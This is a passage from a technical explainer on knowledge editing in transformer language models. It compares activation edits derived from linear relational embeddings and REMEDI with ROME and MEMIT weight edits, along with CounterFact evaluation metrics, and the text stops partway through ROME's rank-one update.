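# Editing facts in language models: activation edits along relation maps compared with ROME and MEMIT weight edits

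## Facts, hidden states and the tests for an edit

Knowledge editing changes a language model's answer to a particular factual question without retraining the whole model. Training data contain errors and go out of date, so researchers want a way to correct one answer with little compute. They also use edits as experiments on the model. If changing one component alters one fact and little else, that is some evidence, though disputable, about where the model stores the fact or how it retrieves it.

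An activation edit changes a vector inside the model while it processes one prompt, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A weight edit changes the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so it lasts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known weight edit, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which inserts a single fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) computes an activation edit from a relation map, a simple function that approximates how the model gets from a subject to an answer. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) instead uses REMEDI,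 an editor trained to produce the activation edit.

### One prompt through a transformer

A capable model continues the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Researchers write the fact behind that answer as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. The same relation links the subject Carol Jantsch to the object tuba. These triples have a direction. "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" mean the same thing to a human reader, but Meng and colleagues, in the MEMIT paper, treat them as two associations that need two edits.

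A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A name may take several tokens. In an example from *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), the last token of "Chrome" is "rome". Suppose for simplicity that the Miles Davis prompt has four tokens, one per word. Each token starts as a vector that encodes the token and its position, then passes through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. Much of the early work on editing uses GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Both are small by present standards.

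Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state of token $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens. In models of this type attention works only backwards: the state at "Davis" can take in "Miles" but nothing from "plays". The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one token at a time:

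$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the token's state as it reaches the MLP. In GPT-2 XL it already includes the layer's attention term, but in GPT-J it does not, because attention and the MLP run in parallel. The function $\gamma$ normalizes the state, the matrix $W_{in}$ expands it into a longer vector, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each entry, and the matrix $W_{out}$ maps the result back to the size of a hidden state. ROME and MEMIT both change $W_{out}$. Their papers call the vector that enters this matrix a key and the vector that leaves it a value, interpreting the first as an address and the second as the content stored there. These terms are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" of attention.

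Each layer adds to a token's hidden state, so the final state is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that attention and the MLPs added. The model makes its prediction from the final hidden state of the prompt's last token, "the". An output matrix turns this state into one number per word of the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The word "trumpet" should get the highest probability.

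Information about Miles Davis therefore has to get from his name to the end of the prompt, so researchers look closely at the last subject token, "Davis". This is the first position where attention can combine the whole name. It also comes before the words that express the relation, so its hidden state is the same whether the prompt continues "plays the" or "was born in", and must support both answers. Hernandez and colleagues describe the lower half of the network as enriching this state with facts about the subject, such as his instrument and birthplace. The model then has to retrieve the fact needed to complete the prompt. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a teaching page from David Bau's laboratory, summarizes work by Geva and others that attributes most of the enrichment to the MLPs and most of the retrieval to attention. The ROME paper identifies the same token through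 causal tracing, a method that damages the subject's input and then restores single hidden states.

### Changing the answer once, or for good

Suppose a researcher wants the answer "guitar". In an activation edit, the model processes the prompt as usual up to some layer, where the researcher replaces the hidden state $\mathbf{s}$ at the token "Davis" with $\mathbf{s} + \Delta\mathbf{s}$. If the edit works, the remaining layers produce what they would have produced for a guitarist; Hernandez and colleagues use Cat Stevens to supply the new object. The edit doesn't change the parameters, so the model answers "trumpet" again the next time it processes the prompt without the intervention.

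A weight edit is made before the prompt runs. ROME changes one $W_{out}$ matrix so that the key for Miles Davis returns a different value. Every later prompt passes through the changed matrix, including prompts about Cat Stevens or bread, and the method is designed to keep the effect on those prompts small. Restoring the original fact about the trumpet requires restoring the old weights.

In the REMEDI paper, Hernandez and colleagues consider this permanence a drawback of weight edits, because the edits change the model's behavior globally and users cannot choose when they apply. Activation edits allow that choice, but a person or a component called a scope detector has to decide for each prompt whether to intervene and at which token. Tests of the two kinds of edit therefore measure different things. For a weight edit, a reworded prompt such as "The instrument that Miles Davis plays is the"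 tests whether the altered matrix still responds to the name in its new surroundings. For an activation edit, somebody must first apply the change again in the new prompt, so the test measures only whether the same $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ works there.

### CounterFact and its scores

Most comparisons of editing methods use CounterFact, a benchmark that Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, and each asks for one edit that makes the model give a false answer. The falsehood is deliberate. Earlier benchmarks often tested answers to which the model already gave a fair probability, and that makes editing look easier than it is. CounterFact's new objects start out with low scores compared with the correct ones. The records derive from ParaRel, a collection of facts with hand-written rewordings, and they cover 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. The new object always suits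 the relation: a city takes the place of a city, a sport the place of a sport. One record looks like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Original fact | (Gazi University, has its headquarters in, Ankara) |
| New object | Glasgow |
| Editing prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Two paraphrase prompts | for example "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Ten neighborhood prompts | for example "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" |
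| Ten generation prompts, some of them repeats | for example "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including" |

**Efficacy** is the share of records for which the edited model, on the editing prompt, gives the new object a higher probability than the original one:

$$P(\text{Glasgow} \mid \text{prompt}) > P(\text{Ankara} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The efficacy test for ROME and MEMIT uses the exact prompt that the method used to compute the edit, so high efficacy may mean only that the model has learned one sentence. For REMEDI, however, Hernandez and colleagues build the edit from a paraphrase and score it on the editing prompt, which already requires some transfer from one wording to another.

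The **paraphrase score** applies the same comparison to the two rewordings. Some rewordings open with an irrelevant sentence. For example, one record changes Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender, and one of its paraphrase prompts is "It is found in the Indomalayan realm. Percy Snow plays in the position of". An edit that depends on the subject's name being at the start of the text may fail on this prompt.

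The **neighborhood score** measures the effect on subjects that the edit should leave unchanged. The Turkish Historical Society also has its headquarters in Ankara, so the test on its prompt reverses the inequality and requires Ankara to remain more probable than Glasgow. Meng and colleagues picked subjects that share the original object because their hidden states should lie close to that of the edited subject, where spillover is most likely. The older question-answering benchmark zsRE uses random control questions. One of its records edits the year the Panzer 58 was commissioned and then tests the model on the end date of the Wave Hill walk-off, which an edit about a tank is unlikely to affect.

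Papers usually report the unedited model's scores as a baseline. These scores are not zero on efficacy or 100 on neighborhood prompts, because the model does not know every fact in the benchmark. Many papers also combine the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores into their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. An editor that scores 100 on efficacy, 100 on paraphrases and 10 on neighborhood prompts gets 25 overall, compared with an ordinary average of 70.

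The other scores need the model to write text. **Fluency** measures repetition, because badly damaged models tend to write the same word over and over. The test takes the model's continuations of prompts such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating", counts the pairs and triples of adjacent words, and computes the entropy of both distributions:

$$-\Big(\tfrac{2}{3}\sum_k f_2(k)\log_2 f_2(k) + \tfrac{4}{3}\sum_k f_3(k)\log_2 f_3(k)\Big)$$

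Here $f_2(k)$ is the $k$-th word pair's share of all pairs, and $f_3(k)$ is the $k$-th triple's share of all triples. The text "baseball baseball baseball baseball" contains only one kind of pair and one kind of triple, so its entropy is zero. Varied text has high entropy, even if it is nonsense.

**Consistency**, which the MEMIT paper calls the reference score, measures whether the new fact shows up when the prompt does not ask for it directly. After a successful edit, the continuation of "The headquarters of Gazi University is surrounded by restaurants including" should resemble writing about Glasgow. The test compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about other subjects that really have the new object, in this case organizations based in Glasgow. It turns each text into a list of word counts, gives less weight to words common to most texts (the tf-idf scheme), and takes the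 cosine similarity of the two lists. Because the score depends only on vocabulary, a passage that names the right streets can score well even if its claims about them are false or incoherent.

REMEDI later introduced a test called **essence**, which checks, for example, that a model edited to place London Bridge in Arizona still describes it as a bridge. Hernandez and colleagues have the model complete "London Bridge is" before and after the edit, and measure the tf-idf similarity of the two descriptions. They sample the text at random, so a perfect match is unlikely even without an edit. It is also undesirable, since a change of location should change some of what the model writes about the bridge. An edit that did nothing would score very well on both essence and neighborhood, so neither score means much without the efficacy score.

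### Preferring the new object and producing it

CounterFact's efficacy score compares only the probabilities of the new and old objects. If an edited model gives "piano" a probability of 30 percent, the new object "guitar" 20 percent and the old object "trumpet" 10 percent, the edit counts as a success, even though a model that picks its most probable word will answer "piano". The stricter test requires the new object to be the model's top prediction. For objects of one token, every edit that passes the stricter test also passes CounterFact's, but not vice versa. The neighborhood score has the same limitation, since a model that now places the Turkish Historical Society in Istanbul still passes if it ranks Ankara above Glasgow.

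Different papers, and sometimes the same paper, use one name for both tests. In the ROME and MEMIT papers, "efficacy" means preference on CounterFact and top prediction on zsRE. This is partly because zsRE does not record an old answer to compare with, as *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out. For edits along a relation map, Hernandez and colleagues report a causality score, which counts an edit as successful only if the first token of the new object becomes the top prediction. A causality score of 80 is therefore usually harder to reach than a CounterFact efficacy of 80.

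Later papers use the same terms for different measures. *HiEdit* (2026) keeps the comparison of probabilities on CounterFact, while *MetaKE* (2026) uses the same three names, efficacy, generalization and specificity, for top-prediction accuracy on zsRE. Park and colleagues define efficacy by whether the model generates the new object. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses generated text. It has the model write a continuation as long as the longer of the two objects and checks whether the continuation contains the new one. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) has the clearest labels, separating "efficacy top" from "efficacy larger".

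Edits are also harder to score when the object has several tokens. *Moir* (2026) reports a preference score based on the average probability of an object's tokens, and an accuracy under teacher forcing, where the test gives the model the object's correct earlier tokens before checking each next one. A model can therefore get two thirds of the credit for a three-token name even if it would never have produced the first token unaided.

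The definition of "specificity" varies just as much. In the original CounterFact score, a neighbor passes if the correct object remains more probable than the new one. *MetaKE* requires the edited model to repeat its own top prediction from before the edit, whether or not that prediction was true. *Moir* requires every token of the neighbor's object to be the top prediction, and it lists this rule as the ROME and MEMIT convention, although it is stricter than theirs. A model that never knew where the Turkish Historical Society has its headquarters can pass the *MetaKE* test and fail the *Moir* test even before any edit.

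## How an edit along a relation map is computed

To make a model treat Miles Davis as a guitarist for one prompt, a researcher adds a vector $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to the hidden state at "Davis". To find this vector, Hernandez and colleagues approximate the model's mapping from subject to object with an affine function, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They then solve for the change in the subject's hidden state that would produce the new object. They call the function a linear relational embedding (LRE), a name taken from Paccanaro and Hinton, who had represented relations as matrices two decades earlier.

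### From the subject state to the object state

Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the hidden state at the last subject token after some chosen layer. Let $\mathbf{o}$ be the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the object. The computation in between is a function of the subject state and the surrounding text $c$, here "plays the":

$$\mathbf{o} = F(\mathbf{s}, c)$$

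$F$ contains all the attention and MLP steps of the remaining layers, so it is far from linear. Close to a given subject state $\mathbf{s}_0$, however, any differentiable function resembles its first-order Taylor expansion:

$$F(\mathbf{s}, c) \approx W(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_0) + F(\mathbf{s}_0, c)$$

Collecting everything that does not depend on $\mathbf{s}$ into one vector $b$ turns this into an affine function:

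$$F(\mathbf{s}, c) \approx W\mathbf{s} + b, \qquad b = F(\mathbf{s}_0, c) - W\mathbf{s}_0$$

The matrix $W$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $\mathbf{s}_0$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $\mathbf{o}$ changes with the $j$-th number in $\mathbf{s}$. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Automatic differentiation, the method used to compute gradients in training, computes $W$ directly from the model.

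An expansion around Miles Davis should work for states very close to his, but nothing guarantees that it works for Carol Jantsch. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesize that for some relations $F$ is nearly affine across all suitable subjects, so that the slope at one musician is roughly the slope at another. To even out the peculiarities of single subjects, they average over $n = 8$ example facts. With $J_i$ for the Jacobian at the $i$-th example, the relation map has

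$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[F(\mathbf{s}_i, c_i) - J_i\mathbf{s}_i\big]$$

These averages recover the affine part of $F$ if the nonlinear remainder and its slope both average to zero over subjects. This is an assumption, and the tests of the finished map show how well it holds for each relation.

For each of the eight examples, the researchers put the other seven facts in front of the prompt, so that the model is more likely to answer with an instrument than with another plausible word. Eight examples were the most that fitted on their graphics card with GPT-J, and the results improved little beyond five. The wording of the prompt also matters little. For the capitals of countries, they estimated separate maps from four templates. The maps' average faithfulness, the share of subjects for which a map and the full model predict the same first token, stayed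 between 84 and 87 percent. Because each template had its own map, we can't tell from this whether a map estimated from one wording works on another.

### Why the slope needs a scale factor

The average Jacobian is too flat. Hernandez and colleagues took pairs of subjects and compared the actual change in the object state from one to the other with the change that $W$ predicts. The actual change was about 2.5 times as large for the sport an athlete plays, and more than four times as large for the capitals of countries. In other words, the model's response is steeper on the way between two subjects than at the subjects themselves, where the Jacobians come from. They therefore multiply $W$ by a constant:

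$$\text{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W\mathbf{s} + b$$

They attribute the problem to layer normalization. The model normalizes $\mathbf{s}$ before using it and normalizes $\mathbf{o}$ before predicting a word, so the length of one vector does not carry over to the other. A Taylor expansion may therefore give the wrong size for a change even when it gets the direction right.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give a clearer account of what goes wrong without the factor. They rearrange the map as

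$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[F(\mathbf{s}_i, c_i) + \beta J_i(\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{s}_i)\big]$$

The average of the $F(\mathbf{s}_i, c_i)$ is the same for every subject, and only the other term depends on the subject. If $\beta$ is too small, the average dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. For example, suppose the average favors "piano" over "trumpet" by 3 points because several of the example musicians are pianists, and the subject term for Miles Davis favors "trumpet" by 2 points when $\beta = 1$. The map then returns "piano". With $\beta = 2.25$, the subject term favors "trumpet" by 4.5 points, so the map returns "trumpet".

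Hernandez and colleagues use $\beta = 2.25$ for GPT-J. Averaged over relations, faithfulness rises from 43 percent at $\beta = 1$ to 59 percent at 2.25. It hardly changes near that value, and they chose 2.25 because the faithfulness and causality scores of the different relations agreed best there. Rohweder and colleagues choose $\beta$ separately for each relation, from six values between 0.5 and 5. They describe this as the original protocol, but Hernandez and colleagues set $\beta$ once per model.

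The best value of $\beta$ also depends on the data. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-J with word pairs made for analogy tests and found that 7 worked best. So $\beta$ is better understood as a correction fitted to a model and a dataset than as a constant of the model.

### Solving for the change in the subject

Suppose that the relation map holds for both Miles Davis, with states $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{o}$, and Cat Stevens, with states $\mathbf{s}'$ and $\mathbf{o}'$:

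$$\mathbf{o} = \beta W\mathbf{s} + b, \qquad \mathbf{o}' = \beta W\mathbf{s}' + b$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes $b$, and solving for the difference between the subjects, $\mathbf{s}' - \mathbf{s}$, gives the edit:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = \frac{W^{-1}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})}{\beta}$$

To get the new object state $\mathbf{o}'$, the researcher runs the model on "Cat Stevens plays the" and records the final state that predicts "guitar". The researcher gets $\mathbf{o}$ by running the Miles Davis prompt without an edit.

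An error in the bias $b$ does not affect the edit, because $b$ has dropped out, but it can easily make the map's predictions wrong. Rohweder and colleagues, unlike Hernandez and colleagues, include $\beta$ in their bias. This changes the map only by a constant vector, so both versions give the same edit.

Hernandez and colleagues drop the factor $1/\beta$ because they found that the edit has to be larger to work well. This makes the edit in GPT-J 2.25 times as long as the derivation gives. According to the fitted map, it should push the object state well past $\mathbf{o}'$. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence for the direction that the map gives than for the distance.

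They also replace the inverse $W^{-1}$ with a low-rank pseudoinverse $W^{\dagger}$, so the edit they actually use is

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o})$$

The singular value decomposition splits $W$ into pairs of directions, one in the subject state and one in the object state. Each pair has a singular value, the factor by which $W$ scales a change along the subject direction when mapping it to the object direction. Inverting $W$ means dividing by these values, and dividing by a very small one produces a very large number. To avoid this, a pseudoinverse of rank $\rho$ uses only the $\rho$ largest singular values and ignores the other directions.

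A case with two dimensions shows the effect. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{o}' - \mathbf{o} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

The full inverse divides 1 by 2 and 0.02 by 0.01, which gives $\Delta\mathbf{s} = (0.5,\ 2)$. Almost all of this edit lies along the weak direction, where it changes the object state by only 0.02. It is also very sensitive to noise. If the true difference in that direction were 0.01, the second entry would drop from 2 to 1. The rank-one pseudoinverse gives $\Delta\mathbf{s} = (0.5,\ 0)$. Under the map, this edit changes the object state by $(1,\ 0)$, so it misses the target by only 0.02 and is about a quarter as long. Short edits are also safer because a first-order approximation becomes less reliable with distance.

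A real model has thousands of weak directions, and together they outweigh the few that matter. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues choose the rank and the layer to edit that give the highest causality score, so their reported success rates are for each map at its best setting. In GPT-J, the best rank is 17 for the gender of a name, 198 for musical instruments and 243 for antonyms. Causality rises with the rank up to roughly 256 and then declines.

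The low rank also limits what the edit can change. With rank 198, $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ lies in a 198-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional state, so the edit leaves the part of Miles Davis's state perpendicular to that subspace unchanged. Copying Cat Stevens's whole state into the prompt would replace that part too. However, the low rank does not guarantee that the edit preserves information about Miles Davis's birthplace, because another relation may well depend on some of the same directions.

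### REMEDI learns the offset from text

REMEDI computes its offset from a description of the new attribute, so it needs no Cat Stevens. In the notation of this section, its editor replaces $\mathbf{s}$ with

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{s} + W_R\,\mathbf{h}_{attr} + b_R$$

To obtain $\mathbf{h}_{attr}$, the researchers run the model on a sentence such as "Miles Davis plays the guitar" and average its hidden states over the words after the name. A trained matrix $W_R$ and vector $b_R$ turn this average into an offset for the subject. They are unrelated to the Jacobian and bias of a relation map.

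In the REMEDI paper, Hernandez and colleagues consider a simpler way to train them, as a classifier that detects whether a subject's state encodes an attribute. They reject it because a state may encode information that the model does not use when it generates text. They instead insert $\mathbf{z}$ into the frozen model, look at what the model predicts, and adjust $W_R$ and $b_R$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{tgt} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{prior} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

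The target term rewards the new object. It is the negative log-probability of "guitar" after the edit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{tgt} = -\log p(\text{guitar} \mid \text{prompt},\ \mathbf{s} := \mathbf{z})$$

The prior term penalizes the old object, since the model begins with a strong association between Miles Davis and the trumpet:

$$\mathcal{L}_{prior} = \log p(\text{trumpet} \mid \text{prompt},\ \mathbf{s} := \mathbf{z})$$

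With these two terms alone, the editor could succeed by making the model predict "guitar" everywhere, even straight after the name. The last term therefore compares the edited model with the unedited one at the tokens between the subject and the final prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \sum_{i} D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<i},\ \mathbf{s} := \mathbf{z})\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

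For CounterFact they set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$. In another experiment they assign occupations to people whom the prompt identifies only by first name. They set $\lambda_1 = 0$ in that experiment because the model has no prior information about these people.

Hernandez and colleagues trained a single editor on 5,000 records to handle all the relations in CounterFact. The editor receives the relation only through the text of the attribute, so a new edit requires a sentence but no further training. However, the test records come from the same benchmark, so the results provide more evidence about new facts than about new kinds of relation. The researchers trained a separate editor for the occupations, and they named the need for training data from the right domain as the method's main limitation.

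A successful edit along a relation map is also better evidence of how the unedited model represents an attribute than a successful REMEDI edit. The map is computed from the model's own derivatives at eight facts, and only its layer and rank are chosen for how well they change answers. REMEDI is trained on thousands of examples to change the answer, so it can find an offset that works even if the unedited model never represents the attribute that way.

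### Linear relational concepts

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the inverted relation map to find one direction for each combination of relation and object, such as "located in country: France". They take the training facts with that object, carry their object states back to the subject side, average the results and scale the average to length one:

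$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_o = \text{mean}\big[W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o} - b)\big], \qquad \mathbf{v}_o = \tilde{\mathbf{v}}_o / \|\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_o\|$$

To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtract the vector for France and add the one for Germany:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = \alpha\,\|\mathbf{s}\|\,(\mathbf{v}_{Germany} - \mathbf{v}_{France})$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Their paper calls it $\beta$, but it is not the $\beta$ above. Before the scaling to length one, the bias cancels in the difference between the two vectors, leaving $W^{\dagger}$ applied to the difference between two average object states. This is Hernandez and colleagues' edit with averages in place of a single source subject. When Chanin and colleagues restate the original edit, they write the difference as $\mathbf{o} - \mathbf{o}'$, which would push the subject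 away from the new object, but their own edit has the right order.

They change how the edit enters the model by applying it at every layer, because later tokens could otherwise still read the unedited subject from the layers before the edit. They also estimate the map differently, using rank 192 for all relations and taking object states from an earlier layer, averaged over all the object's tokens. The original map uses only the object's first token, so it can't distinguish Bill Gates from Bill Clinton. The changes to the object state made the vectors better at classifying subjects, raising accuracy on Llama 2 from 74 to 81 percent, but did not make the edits more successful. The success rate on Llama 2 was 78 percent with either version. On GPT-J it was 86 percent with the final layer and first token, and 84 percent with the earlier layer and averaged tokens. An edit counts as successful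 if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is a weaker requirement than the causality score of Hernandez and colleagues.

They were puzzled that, when they estimated the map from a single fact, the vector for an object classified subjects correctly 69 percent of the time if that fact had a different object, but only 31 percent if it had the same one. The formulas may explain why. If one fact supplies both the map and the object state, then $\mathbf{o} - b$ equals $W\mathbf{s}_0$, and the pseudoinverse just returns part of that fact's subject state. This vector involves no comparison with other objects, so it contains little information about what distinguishes France from Germany.

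### Constant difference vectors

A researcher can also compute an offset from averages, without a Jacobian. They average the hidden states of known guitarists, subtract the average for known trumpeters, and add the difference to the hidden state of any trumpeter. Chanin and colleagues tested a version of this with averages scaled to length one. It succeeded in 56 percent of cases on GPT-J, compared with 84 percent for the vectors from the inverted map. This is probably because the guitarists in a sample also differ from the trumpeters in other ways, such as period or nationality, and the offset includes those differences too. The pseudoinverse keeps only changes in directions that affect the object state.

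*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives a similar explanation. It starts from the well-known claim that in word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, man is to woman as king is to queen. Vector arithmetic for such analogies is only somewhat effective on the raw hidden states of Llama 2. The paper hypothesizes that irrelevant information interferes, and that the arithmetic works properly only within a subspace that represents meaning.

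Other work uses a constant vector to get from a subject to its own object, for example from Poland to Warsaw. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that for capitals, uppercasing and past tenses, a key part of the model's mechanism reduces to adding a vector, typically in the MLPs. As a relation map, this amounts to replacing $W$ with the identity matrix:

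$$\mathbf{o} \approx \mathbf{s} + \text{mean}_i\,[\mathbf{o}_i - \mathbf{s}_i]$$

Hernandez and colleagues tested this map under the name Translation and found it less faithful than the LRE for every type of relation they studied. Xia and Kalita found that how much the matrix and the vector each matter depends on the relation. When they kept the matrix but left out the bias in GPT-J, faithfulness fell only from 95 to 90 percent for word forms such as plurals and past tenses, but from 61 to 40 percent for the other relations. Constant vectors could not reproduce the word-form relations. For the colors of things, tested in several languages on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, a constant vector reached 45 percent and the matrix alone only 19. A relation map needs both the matrix and the vector to cover many kinds of relation, although the edit derived from it uses only the matrix.

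### What the edits need at run time

The methods differ in how much of the preparation a user can reuse:

| Method | Prepared in advance | Reusable for | Needed for each edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted LRE | A matrix from eight facts, plus a layer and a rank | Any subject and object of one relation | Another subject that has the new object |
| REMEDI | One editor trained on 5,000 records | All relations in the training data | The new fact as a sentence |
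| Linear relational concepts | A vector for each object of a relation | Any subject of that relation | The vectors for the old and new objects |
| Difference of averages | An average state for each object of a relation | Any subject of that relation | The averages for the old and new objects |

Like any activation edit, an edit along a relation map also needs the subject's position, because none of the formulas includes a step for finding it. REMEDI takes the position as an input, and the other methods assume that the user knows which token ends the name. This is easy in the experiments, because the researchers insert the name into a template. In ordinary text the name may occur several times, and the user has to choose which one to edit. In the experiment on occupations, Hernandez and colleagues edit the last mention before the prediction. If a prompt refers to Miles Davis only as "the trumpeter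 who recorded *Kind of Blue*", a search for his name would find no token to edit.

Except for REMEDI, these methods also require the user to know which relation the prompt is about, because the matrix or vector for musical instruments doesn't help with a question about birthplaces. REMEDI users don't have to choose a matrix, but they still have to decide which new attribute, if any, to use for the prompt. A scope detector can make these decisions, but any mistakes it makes become errors in the edit.

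## How ROME and MEMIT rewrite weights

ROME and MEMIT change $W_{out}$, which the model applies to every token of every later prompt. How well an edit stays limited to Miles Davis therefore depends on how much the vector entering $W_{out}$ at "Davis" differs from the vectors at other tokens.

### The output matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat $W_{out}$ as a linear associative memory, an idea they take from papers that Kohonen and Anderson published in 1972. Such a memory stores many pairs of vectors, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, in one matrix. (Below, $W$ is short for $W_{out}$ and has nothing to do with the Jacobian of a relation map.) In the simplest case

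$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

If the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying $W$ by a key returns exactly that key's value. Suppose the key $(1, 0)$ has the value $(3, 1)$ and the key $(0, 1)$ has the value $(0, 2)$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and each key retrieves its own value. The vector $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ lies between the two keys and retrieves a mixture of their values, $(2.4,\ 2)$.

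A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, so at most 6,400 keys can be perpendicular. A memory that holds more pairs has to compromise. With the keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the best compromise minimizes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, and it satisfies

$$WKK^T = VK^T$$

The idea that MLPs work as memories predates ROME. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treat each individual unit inside an MLP as a memory whose key is the unit's row of $W_{in}$ and whose value is its column of $W_{out}$. The MLP's output is the sum of these columns, each weighted by how strongly the input activates its unit. They sampled 160 units from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 texts that activated each unit most. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, such as texts that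 end in "substitutes" or texts about television shows.

However, a typical input activated hundreds of units per layer. In at least about 68 percent of cases, the top-ranked word for the layer as a whole was not the top-ranked word for any single unit. This makes it reasonable to consider all the activations together, as ROME does. Its key is the full list of unit activations at one token, and its value is the MLP's output. The terms vary between papers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "keys" for the activations, as ROME does, but "values" for the vectors of single units, as Geva and colleagues do.

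Meng and colleagues derive their updates by assuming that training has left $W$ at the least-squares optimum for the facts it stores. This is a strong assumption, because training minimizes errors in predicting text. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formulas from a weaker requirement, that the new matrix return nearly the same outputs as the old one for a set of keys $K_0$. The update therefore makes sense as a way to limit changes to those outputs, even if $W$ never stored facts as pairs.

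### A key for the subject

To get the key for Miles Davis, ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in his name, and records the input to $W$ at "Davis" in the chosen layer. It averages the results over $N$ such texts:

$$k^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + \text{Miles Davis})$$

The prefixes $x_j$ are necessary because the vector at "Davis" depends on the words before it. The main text of the ROME paper gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but its appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. Without prefixes, the overall CounterFact score fell from 89.2 to 86.1. More or longer prefixes made almost no difference.

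Because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, an edit to Miles Davis's instrument and an edit to his birthplace use the same key. The relation affects only the value, which the model retrieves in every prompt that mentions Miles Davis.

### A value for the new fact

ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at "Davis" with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the model run, and adjusts $z$ until the model predicts "guitar". At this stage the weights stay as they are, so the search is itself a kind of activation edit. The loss is

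$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P\big(\text{guitar} \mid x_j + \text{prompt},\ m := z\big) + D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid p',\ m := z)\ \|\ P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

where $m := z$ marks the replaced output and $p'$ is the prompt "Miles Davis is a". The first term rewards the new object after each of the random prefixes. The second term penalizes any change in how the model continues $p'$, because a vector that makes the model predict "guitar" could also make it describe Miles Davis as a guitar. The vector $z$ with the lowest loss becomes $v^*$.

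The penalty covers only this one description. The loss doesn't measure whether the model still gives the correct birthplace for Miles Davis, even though a prompt about his birthplace will also retrieve $v^*$. The penalty's strength differs between publications. The formula weights both terms equally, but the appendix of the ROME paper gives the penalty a weight of 100, and the MEMIT paper reports 0.0625 for ROME on GPT-J.

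The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss is low enough. A complete edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

### The rank-one update

ROME now needs a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that returns $v^*$ for $k^*$ and otherwise stays as close as possible to the least-squares solution:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k^* = v^*$$

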